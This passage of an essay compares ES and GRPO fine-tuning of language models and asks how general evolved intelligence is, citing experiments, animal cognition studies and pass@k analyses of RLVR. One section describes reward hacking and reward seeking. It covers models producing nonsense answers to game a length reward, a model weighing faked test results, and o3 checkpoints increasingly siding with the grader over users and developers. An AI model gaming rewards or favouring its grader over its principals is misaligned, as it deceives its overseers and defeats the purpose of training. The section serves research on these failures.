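Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion weights, with ES and with GRPO on four tasks. The tasks were Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target; mathematics problems; chemistry questions; and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had only 200 training problems. ES used 30 copies of the model per step, and GRPO made eight attempts per problem without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

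When each copy of the model learned a single task, the accuracies were close:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks one after another. With 300 steps per task, ES badly damaged what the model had learned earlier, so they limited it to 100. Averaged over three runs, the final accuracies were:

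| Task | ES after all four tasks | GRPO after all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.9% ± 8.8 | 70.5% ± 3.8 |
| Mathematics | 69.9% ± 1.0 | 74.3% ± 5.8 |
| Chemistry | 73.8% ± 1.6 | 66.1% ± 7.1 |
| BoolQ | 87.5% ± 0.6 | 89.8% ± 1.3 |

ES averaged 74% overall and GRPO averaged 75%. ES scored higher in chemistry and lower elsewhere, but the runs varied too much for most of these gaps to show a real difference between the algorithms. Even before training, the model averaged 61.4% on mathematics in the ES runs and 66.2% in the GRPO runs.

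ES seemed to transfer more to tasks the model had not yet trained on. Under ES, the chemistry score rose from about 64% to 69% before chemistry training began, while under GRPO it fell by a point. The contrast was weaker on a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, where training on Countdown improved mathematics by about three points under either method. In that check, which used a single run, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% by the end of the sequence under ES but did not fall under GRPO.

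ES and GRPO had opposite side effects on two benchmarks outside the four tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score fell at every stage under ES, from 77.5% to 73.8%, and rose by 0.8 points under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so a gain of 2.2 points is about a dozen answers. The steady fall on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance, although Hoy and colleagues don't report how much scores on either benchmark varied between runs.

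Drift on other tasks was also greater under ES on average. Hoy and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much each stage of training changed the model's output probabilities. For each run, they divided the change on the tasks outside the current stage by the change on the task in training. The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11 across only three runs. The difference is about 1.25 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. In one GRPO run, chemistry training shifted the model's answers on BoolQ more than a hundred times as much as in the median run.

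These results fit Karpathy's ranking for the skills that the objective measures, since two very different algorithms reached similar accuracy on them. Differences are more likely in abilities that the objective doesn't measure, such as general knowledge. Nothing in the objective preserves those abilities, so whether they survive training depends on how the algorithm changes the weights.

### How ES and GRPO change the weights

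ES moves the weights much farther than GRPO does, and it changes far more of them. Hoy and colleagues treated each set of weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions and measured the straight-line distance between the original and trained weights. The distance was 87.3 for ES and 1.0 for GRPO after the first task, and 173.0 and 1.84 after the fourth. The ES changes were roughly 90 to 100 times as large throughout. About 88% of the weights barely moved under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES.

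Random wandering explains almost all of the distance under ES. If the *d* weights of a model had no effect on the reward, the expected squared distance after *T* steps would be

$$\mathrm{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With a learning rate of 0.00075, four billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. Both match the measurements almost exactly. The improvement on the task comes from a small, consistent movement within the large random one.

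Evolution is similar, because many genetic changes have no effect on reproduction and accumulate by chance. Hoy and colleagues cite work that found comparable random walks in the evolution of an influenza virus.

ES and GRPO changed the model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions, yet the solutions they reached were closely connected. Hoy and colleagues averaged the two sets of trained weights in different proportions and tested the blends. If the two solutions had been incompatible, the blends should have performed badly, a drop that researchers call a loss barrier. They found no such barrier, and most blends did about as well as one would expect from the accuracies of the two trained models, or better.

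A plausible reason is that both methods started from the same pretrained model and added a small skill. That model can move some distance in almost any direction without losing its abilities, so ES can move it far before doing damage. GRPO takes a short, direct path and preserves general knowledge mainly by stopping early. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model further along GRPO's direction than training had, its general abilities fell faster per unit of distance than along the ES direction or a random one.

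### Conflicting results on accuracy and forgetting

Other experiments have given conflicting results about which algorithm learns better. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights on Countdown, and ES performed best on all of them. On average it improved accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings. On the smallest model, accuracy stayed below 1% with GRPO but reached 14.4% with ES. They argue that a weak model rarely produces a good answer for GRPO to reinforce, whereas ES can change the weights and get a slightly better model to continue from.

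Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result with some of the same models. GRPO won seven of their eight comparisons, though usually by only three or four points. On Countdown, the experiments overlap directly:

| Model | Experiment | ES | GRPO (best setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
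| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Abdi and colleagues reused the ES program of Qiu and colleagues but took GRPO from a different software library. On the Llama model, the two papers' ES scores agree to within two points and their GRPO scores differ by 23 points, so most of the disagreement on that model comes from GRPO's performance. Qiu and colleagues searched for good GRPO settings separately for each model, so too little tuning is not an obvious explanation. On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the later experiment, which suggests that the evaluation or the length of training also differed. The 2025 result in favor of ES is therefore weak evidence that ES is the better algorithm.

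The disagreement about forgetting is easier to resolve. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers and found that ES changed its output probabilities less than GRPO did at similar levels of reward. They took this as a sign that ES preserved the model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues tested one of those abilities directly. They tracked a model's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark of choosing the best ending for a short description, while the model learned Countdown. The score eventually fell about 10% below its best level under ES but stayed steady under GRPO.

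The experiments measured change on different tasks. Hoy and colleagues found that, right after Countdown training, ES had also changed the model's outputs on Countdown slightly less than GRPO had. As training continued, however, ES changed the outputs more than GRPO did on most other tasks. A small change on the trained task therefore does not guarantee a small change on others.

The length of training matters too. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with ES made nearly all its gains on Countdown in the first 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling. The random-walk formula accounts for this. Once the reward stops improving, further steps add only noise, and the distance from the original model grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 500 steps, that distance would be about 1.6 times as large as after 200. A larger population would reduce it, but cutting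 it to a tenth would take 100 times as many copies of the model per step.

Qiu and colleagues' reward for short answers depended only on length, so a model could score well with nonsense of the right length. GRPO sometimes learned to do this unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, but ES did not in any of their runs. Qiu and colleagues think the main reason is that ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of slightly different models. A trick that works only with exactly the right weights fails in most of these noisy copies, so it earns little reward. However, their evidence comes from one model and one simple reward.

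### How far ES resembles natural selection

Despite the word "evolution" in its name, ES is a weak stand-in for natural selection, mainly because every model in these experiments had already learned from trillions of words. The experiments are therefore a weak comparison of natural selection and reinforcement learning. Hoy and colleagues' longest single-task runs tested 30 copies at each of 300 steps, or 9,000 variants of a model that could already read, write and solve most of the mathematics problems. If the model had started from random weights, all 30 copies would have scored zero, leaving no differences in score to guide the algorithm's updates.

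ES also has no genome or period of development. It changes the weights directly, whereas a mutation changes instructions for growing a brain, so no genomic bottleneck forces ES to find compact rules. ES also lacks recombination, which was the main source of gain in MacKay's estimate. Each step combines the noise from all 30 copies into a single new model, so there are no separate lineages to exchange parts.

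The setup also lacks an ecology. An animal's predators, prey and rivals evolve in response to it, so if gazelles become faster, cheetahs eventually do too. The copies face the same 200 questions throughout, and the Countdown puzzles don't get harder as a model learns to solve them.

In one respect, ES is closer to GRPO than to evolution. With small noise and many copies, its average update points in the direction that raises the reward fastest, which is the direction gradient methods calculate. ES also moves the model away from the noise in copies that did badly, whereas an animal's death does not correct its relatives' genomes. The experiments therefore compare two ways of adjusting a pretrained model under one narrow reward. They can show that the choice between the two matters little for the trained skill, but not what a population would become after millions of generations in a changing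 world.

### Whether models come to seek reward itself

An algorithm that selects for high reward does not have to produce a system that thinks about reward. Natural selection mostly produced animals that do not think about genetic fitness, because it worked through innate rewards in ancestors that had no concept of fitness. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a lot of text about graders and reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to aim directly for a high score.

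This habit differs from cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward-hacking as taking actions that designers did not intend but that earn a high reward, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A model that considers faking software test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. The nonsense answers in the experiment on short answers were reward-hacking, and the model did not need to think about its grader to produce them.

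Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users or developers, wanted something else. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. All the versions came from one run and learned from the same kind of documents, so the comparison links the change to the additional reinforcement learning.

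The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a training-course project with public code and results, applied the same method to those versions. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication does not overturn the finding about o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of RLVR makes a model seek reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* would predict a difference in this direction if o3's training was longer or more varied than Olmo's, but OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training for outsiders to check.

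## How general is the intelligence that evolution produced?

Karpathy's view assumes that selection pushes animals towards general competence, and biologists and psychologists have argued about that assumption for decades. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different ones, and the same appears to be true of some other animals. But many animals have one outstanding ability that serves a single purpose, and species often lose abilities they no longer use.

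### The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in the early twentieth century and attributed it to a single underlying quantity, which psychologists call *g*. To estimate it, researchers give many people the same set of tests and find the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between people.

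Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that *g*, the general factor of intelligence, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores on cognitive tests. The existence of *g* became widely accepted after John Carroll analysed more than 460 data sets in 1993. It predicts school results, job performance and survival better than narrower abilities do.

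The 40% figure implies weaker links between tests than it might suggest. If a set of *k* tests all correlate with each other equally, at *r*, the share of variation that the best weighted average captures is

$$\text{share}=\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With ten tests, a share of 40% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The formula also gives a share of 10% for ten unrelated tests and 20% for five. A percentage from a short set of tests therefore overstates how closely the abilities are linked.

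### General factors in other animals

Burkart and colleagues found that the best evidence for *g* outside humans comes from mice. A common set of five tests measures how quickly a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid an unpleasant stimulus, follow a route through a maze, tell smells apart and find a platform hidden under water. One factor usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in mice's scores. Mice that score high on this factor are also better at reasoning by exclusion. Training a mouse's working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) raises its score.

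The results for apes conflict. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees found two separate factors, while a study of 99 others on a similar set of tasks found a single factor. In the second study, genetic differences accounted for about half the variation in that factor, and the results held up when the researchers retested most of the animals two years later. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) used 17 tasks with seven primate species and found no general factor. Among birds, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* reports that most species tested resemble mice and people, but song sparrows do not.

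Researchers can also compare whole species. One analysis combined nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, and a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. The great apes outperformed every other group, and species with larger brains tended to score higher.

Burkart and colleagues attribute most of the negative results to small samples, but small samples can also produce false positives. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers often misuse the standard method for finding a general factor. They collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of 0.185. By the formula above, five tests with that correlation would give a first factor explaining 35% of the variation, which looks like a typical result for mice. The evidence therefore supports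 a weak tendency for animals that do well on one task to do well on others, with wide differences between species and methods.

### Why a general factor may not mean general intelligence

Abilities can be positively correlated without an all-purpose ability behind them. Expensive cars tend to accelerate faster, brake harder and ride more smoothly than cheap ones, so tests of cars would reveal a general factor (*g*), even though cars can only drive. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general an individual is.

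Several commentaries published with Burkart and colleagues' review propose alternative explanations. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that harmful mutations often affect the whole brain, so an animal with more of them would do worse at everything even if its mind consisted entirely of specialised parts. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that many animal tests measure how quickly an animal learns to associate a cue with food, whatever they are supposed to measure. David Shuker and colleagues question the comparisons of wild primates, because observers of larger groups watch more animals and so record more tool use and deception.

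These objections also affect the comparison with AI. Testing whether animals or models that do well at one task also do well at others would show whether their abilities vary together, but not how many kinds of problem they can solve. Arden and Zietsch note that an elephant that is smart for its species would still lack the abilities a bat needs.

### The modular account

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind consists largely of modules, each evolved to solve a particular problem. When a problem affects reproduction and recurs in much the same form for many generations, selection can produce a dedicated solution that works quickly and with little learning. An all-purpose reasoner would have to work out which of the things it senses matter and then choose among an enormous number of possible actions, which would take too long for an animal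 that has just spotted a hawk.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a puzzle with the same logical form, in which the cards represented four drinkers and the rule was that anyone drinking beer had to be over 19. About three-quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

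Cosmides attributed such results to a module for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Critics reply that the puzzles differ in other ways, since people have to judge whether a rule is true in one and find who is breaking it in the other. Under either explanation, people can fail a problem in one form and solve it easily in another, a pattern that commentators call jagged when it appears in a model.

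Burkart and colleagues think that minds combine modules with general learning. Selection can guide what animals learn about while leaving the learning process general. For example, animals may learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. Practice can also make a learned skill look like a module. A student who solves algebraic equations quickly and effortlessly did not inherit a module for algebra, so speed alone is poor evidence that an ability is innate.

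### Food-caching birds and blind cavefish

Some birds have an unusually specialised memory. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. In 2002 Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska, where winters are harsh, with others from Colorado. Kept in the same laboratory conditions, the Alaskan birds stored more food and were better at remembering locations, but no better at remembering colours. They also had a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. A general improvement in memory would have helped with colours as well as locations, so the result is evidence for a specialised improvement, though the two populations may also differ for reasons unrelated to storing food.

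Species can lose abilities that stop being useful, as Mexican cavefish have lost their sight. River populations of *Astyanax mexicanus* can see, but several populations in dark caves have lost their eyes. Cavefish embryos still begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate. Crossing fish from two caves sometimes produces young that can see, because each parent supplies working copies of genes that the other lacks. Blindness must therefore have evolved more than once.

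Biologists have proposed three causes, which may all contribute:

- **Energy.** Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that eyes and the brain tissue that serves them use about 15% of the resting energy of a one-gram fish, and about 5% in a larger one. A blind fish in the dark saves that energy.
- **Side effects.** Some of the developmental changes that shrink the eyes also enlarge the jaws and increase the number of taste buds, which help a fish feed in the dark.
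- **Neglect.** In a cave, a mutation that damages the eyes no longer reduces reproduction, so selection does not remove it.

An unused trait disappears slowly if selection doesn't act against it. Suppose that a working eye needs 50 genes and that a mutation disables any given gene once in a million copies per generation. If blindness has no effect on reproduction, it takes about 14,000 generations to reach a 50% chance that the whole population has lost at least one of those genes. A mutation that gives a 1% advantage by saving energy would spread in about 700 generations, as in the earlier example.

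Selection maintains an ability only where ancestors used it, and removes it faster if it takes a lot of energy to maintain. The model that Hoy and colleagues trained with an evolution strategy similarly lost general knowledge, since nothing in the reward protected it. Evolution pushes a species towards competence across the problems of its own environment, so how general the resulting mind is depends on how varied that environment is.

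### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) directly compares humans with their closest relatives. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, even young children should do better than apes on every kind of task. If humans have specialised in learning from each other, children should do better mainly on social tasks.

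Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks:

| Domain | Area | What the tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Space | Remembering where food is; tracking hidden, rotated and swapped objects |
| Physical | Quantity | Choosing the larger amount; adding amounts |
| Physical | Causality | Locating food from a noise or a bulge; using a tool; choosing a tool that works |
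| Social | Social learning | Copying a solution |
| Social | Communication | Understanding and giving hints; noticing whether someone is paying attention |
| Social | Theory of mind | Following a gaze; working out what someone is trying to do |

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time, and both ape species about a third of the time. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), a news report, describes a task with food inside a tube, in which the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while the children copied the experimenter's method.

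The result fits specialisation better than a general advantage, but the comparison was uneven. All the experimenters were human, so only the children were interpreting the behaviour of their own species. Frans de Waal and three other primatologists raised this objection in 2008. It applies mainly to the social tasks, where the difference appeared.

Results from other species suggest that the tests may be too coarse to measure general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and found largely comparable scores. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either these abilities are widespread among animals or the tasks miss important differences. The children's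 scores did not show a general factor either, although older people's test scores reliably do.

Herrmann and colleagues call their explanation the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They propose that an early talent for learning from others gives children access to what earlier generations worked out, and that children's skills in other areas then grow. A fairly narrow inherited difference could lead to very broad adult abilities. If so, much of human generality comes from what people learn from each other, which supports the view that data and inherited structure matter more than the choice between natural selection and reinforcement learning.

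### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Chimpanzees have also seemed to beat people at a mental task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed chimpanzees and university students five numerals scattered across a touchscreen. White squares then replaced the numerals, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had covered. When the numerals appeared for 0.65 seconds, the students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu were both right about 80% of the time. At 0.21 seconds, which is too short for the eyes to scan the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

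Ayumu had practised for far longer than the students, so the result doesn't prove that young chimpanzees remember briefly shown images better than humans do, though many people took it as proof. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people who practised the task matched his accuracy. Their finding shows that humans can reach that level, but not how many could or whether they would need as much practice as he did.

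In a later chimpanzee study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, the animals made more errors as sequences of two-digit numerals got longer, even when all the numerals stayed visible. Some of the difficulty in such tasks therefore does not come from memory. A single score reflects a mix of memory, practice and the difficulty of ordering numerals. The same caution applies when comparing a model that has trained on thousands of problems similar to those in a test with people who have seen none.

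### Moravec's paradox

Sutton referred to Moravec's paradox in his interview with Patel. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers at an adult level but could not match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract thought, in his account, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly and find it hard only because evolution has had little time to improve it. Engineers therefore have far more accumulated design to match when they try to reproduce an old skill.

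Narayanan disputes both the observation and the explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026. He says that nobody has tested the paradox on a representative sample of tasks, and that it seems true because AI researchers ignore half of the possibilities. His examples can be arranged as follows:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
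| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; deciphering lost scripts |

Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, because they are already solved, or to tasks that are hard for both, because nobody makes progress on them. If 100 tasks were divided evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for humans and easy or hard for AI, human difficulty would not predict AI difficulty. But anyone who looked only at the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other would see a perfect negative relationship.

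Narayanan disputes the explanation, arguing that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed domains with complete rules, such as moving blocks on a table. Reasoning about law or medicine also needs common sense, which depends on the older abilities that were supposed to be hard for machines. Computer vision is further evidence against the explanation, because sight is ancient, yet machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. Language is also a counterexample, because it is recent in evolutionary terms, yet computers handled it poorly for decades.

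Narayanan's criticism of the sampling shows that the paradox is unproven, not that it is false. A better test would fix a list of tasks in advance and date each skill by which animals share it. His claim that superhuman reasoning is a myth has held up only in part. Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though formal mathematics is a closed domain in Narayanan's sense because a computer can check every step. Progress there fits his suggestion that fast and accurate feedback matters more than evolutionary age, which is close to Karpathy's account of verifiability.

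### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. One of them, Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, dismissed the idea of general intelligence on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, published on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people think their intelligence is general because they cannot easily think of problems they cannot solve. He gave chess as an example, saying that humans "suck" at it because they cannot remember enough possible continuations. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also called general intelligence a meaningless concept, though he accepts *g* as a statistical measure.

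Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he described the brain as approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He considered a system general if its design could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

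Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, develop LeCun's side, with LeCun as a co-author. They answer that people work with limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A count shows how tiny. A task that takes *n* yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer can take any of

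$$2^{2^n}$$

forms, because each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs can have either answer. Listing the connections in a human brain takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, as calculated earlier from Zador's figures, so such lists can distinguish at most 2 to that power different brains. With only 52 inputs, there are already more possible tasks than that. Describing each brain in ten times as much detail would raise the limit by just three or four inputs.

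The count is correct, but nearly all of those tasks are lists of answers without any pattern, which nobody would ever want to perform. Every possible computer also fails at almost all of them, so the count can't be used to compare the generality of human and roundworm intelligence.

Hassabis's definition has the opposite weakness of being too broad. Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle carry out the steps of a chess program. But if the program examined a million positions a second and the person took a minute over each, the person would need nearly two years to reproduce one second of its play. Apart from its finite memory, a cheap laptop also meets the Turing standard, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent.

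The useful question between these extremes is how quickly a system can learn the tasks that someone might care about. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn. They grant that people learn an impressive range of skills, but mainly within the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for. Hassabis calls that same range general, so part of the dispute is about what "general" means.

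### A specialist's profile as the yardstick

If human abilities are a specialist's profile, jaggedness measures how much a model differs from that specialist, not how narrow the model is. Suppose a person succeeds at 95% of everyday physical and social tasks and 30% of formal ones, while a model succeeds at 60% of the everyday tasks and 90% of the formal ones. On a test with 80 everyday tasks and 20 formal ones, the person scores 82 and the model 66. With the proportions reversed, the person scores 43 and the model 84. The person's success rates are further apart than the model's, but the person's profile counts as even because jaggedness is defined relative to human abilities.

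Even the typical human pattern of abilities depends on which people are used to define it. Robert Sternberg, another of the commentators on Burkart and colleagues, studied Yup'ik children in rural Alaska who could find their way between villages across frozen tundra without obvious landmarks. Their teachers, who could not do this, considered the children slow because they did badly at school and on standard tests.

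Measuring AI systems against human abilities is still justified in practice, because people designed jobs, tools and buildings around what people can do. An AI system that lacks one ordinary human ability may be unable to finish work it could otherwise do well. A weakness matters much less, in a person or a model, if no employer or colleague ever encounters it.

The evidence from animals removes the contrast in Karpathy's argument between general minds and narrow ones, because natural selection produced specialists too. Their specialities cover whatever their ancestors repeatedly had to deal with, and in humans these include learning from other people. Karpathy's claim that different pressures produce different intelligence profiles does not depend on this contrast. Chickadees of the same species from Alaska and Colorado support that claim on a small scale.

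## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out those from pretraining?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a language model that has already learned from trillions of words of text. If RLVR only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, the model's capability profile comes mainly from that text. The reward has more influence on the profile, as Karpathy's view requires, if RLVR creates abilities that the base model lacked. Researchers have debated this since April 2025, mostly testing it by giving models many attempts at the same problem.

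### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large *k* indicates whether a model can solve a problem at all. Training can raise one and lower the other. In this invented example, a model becomes much better at problem A and nearly loses the ability to solve problem B:

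| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 20% | 3% | 11.5% |
| Pass@1 after training | 60% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Pass@100 before training | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Pass@100 after training | 100% | 10% | 55% |

In practice, researchers make a larger number of attempts *n*, count the correct ones *c*, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include a success:

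$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Five correct answers in 1,000 attempts, for example, give a pass@100 of 41%.

### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition. They also tested models on programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version.

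One training run shows the two measures moving apart. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
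| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 points on new problems, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. The later training therefore mostly made the model better at problems it had already practised.

Lucky guesses could in principle explain the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model had one for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess would rarely pass all the tests.

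On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. A model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts tested. A network of that size can therefore learn to solve more problems, but it did not do so through RLVR.

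### How training can make correct answers rarer

RLVR can make a correct method rarer without ever penalising it. Suppose that a model can solve a problem by a common method A or a rare method B, and that both always work. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable weight *z* for each method and one for wrong answers. Plain gradient learning then changes the difference between the weights for A and B in proportion to

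$$(p_A-p_B)(1-p_A-p_B)$$

where *p* is how often the model uses each method. The difference keeps growing as long as A is more common and the model still makes mistakes. If the model starts with A 30% of the time and B 3%, then by the time it is right 95% of the time, A has risen to 93.3% and B has fallen to 1.7%. Under the replicator equation, equally successful variants keep the same ratio, so B would have risen to 8.6%.

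In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) call this effect distribution sharpening. Their method favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the reward. They report that it improves pass@256 in mathematics while preserving single-attempt accuracy. Some of the loss of variety therefore comes from the training algorithm rather than the reward.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured the loss question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. Their main example was ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights from researchers at Nvidia. Its developers had given it unusually long RLVR training and argued in 2025 that this let it solve problems its starting model could not. The revised results include these comparisons:

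| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses. ProRL's losses outnumber its gains by far too much to be chance, but the difference for Phi-4 could easily be chance. The starting models also had few unsolved questions left to gain. ProRL's starting model had failed on only 841 questions. After training, the model solved 5.7% of those and failed on 6.8% of the questions it had previously solved.

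A model's wording can become more varied while its answers become less varied. On the mathematics benchmarks, an earlier version of ProRL was more uncertain about each next token than its starting model, but its final answers varied much less. The entropy of those answers, a measure of how widely they spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. When a problem has one correct answer, less variety is good if the model settles on that answer.

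### Reliability and the capability profile

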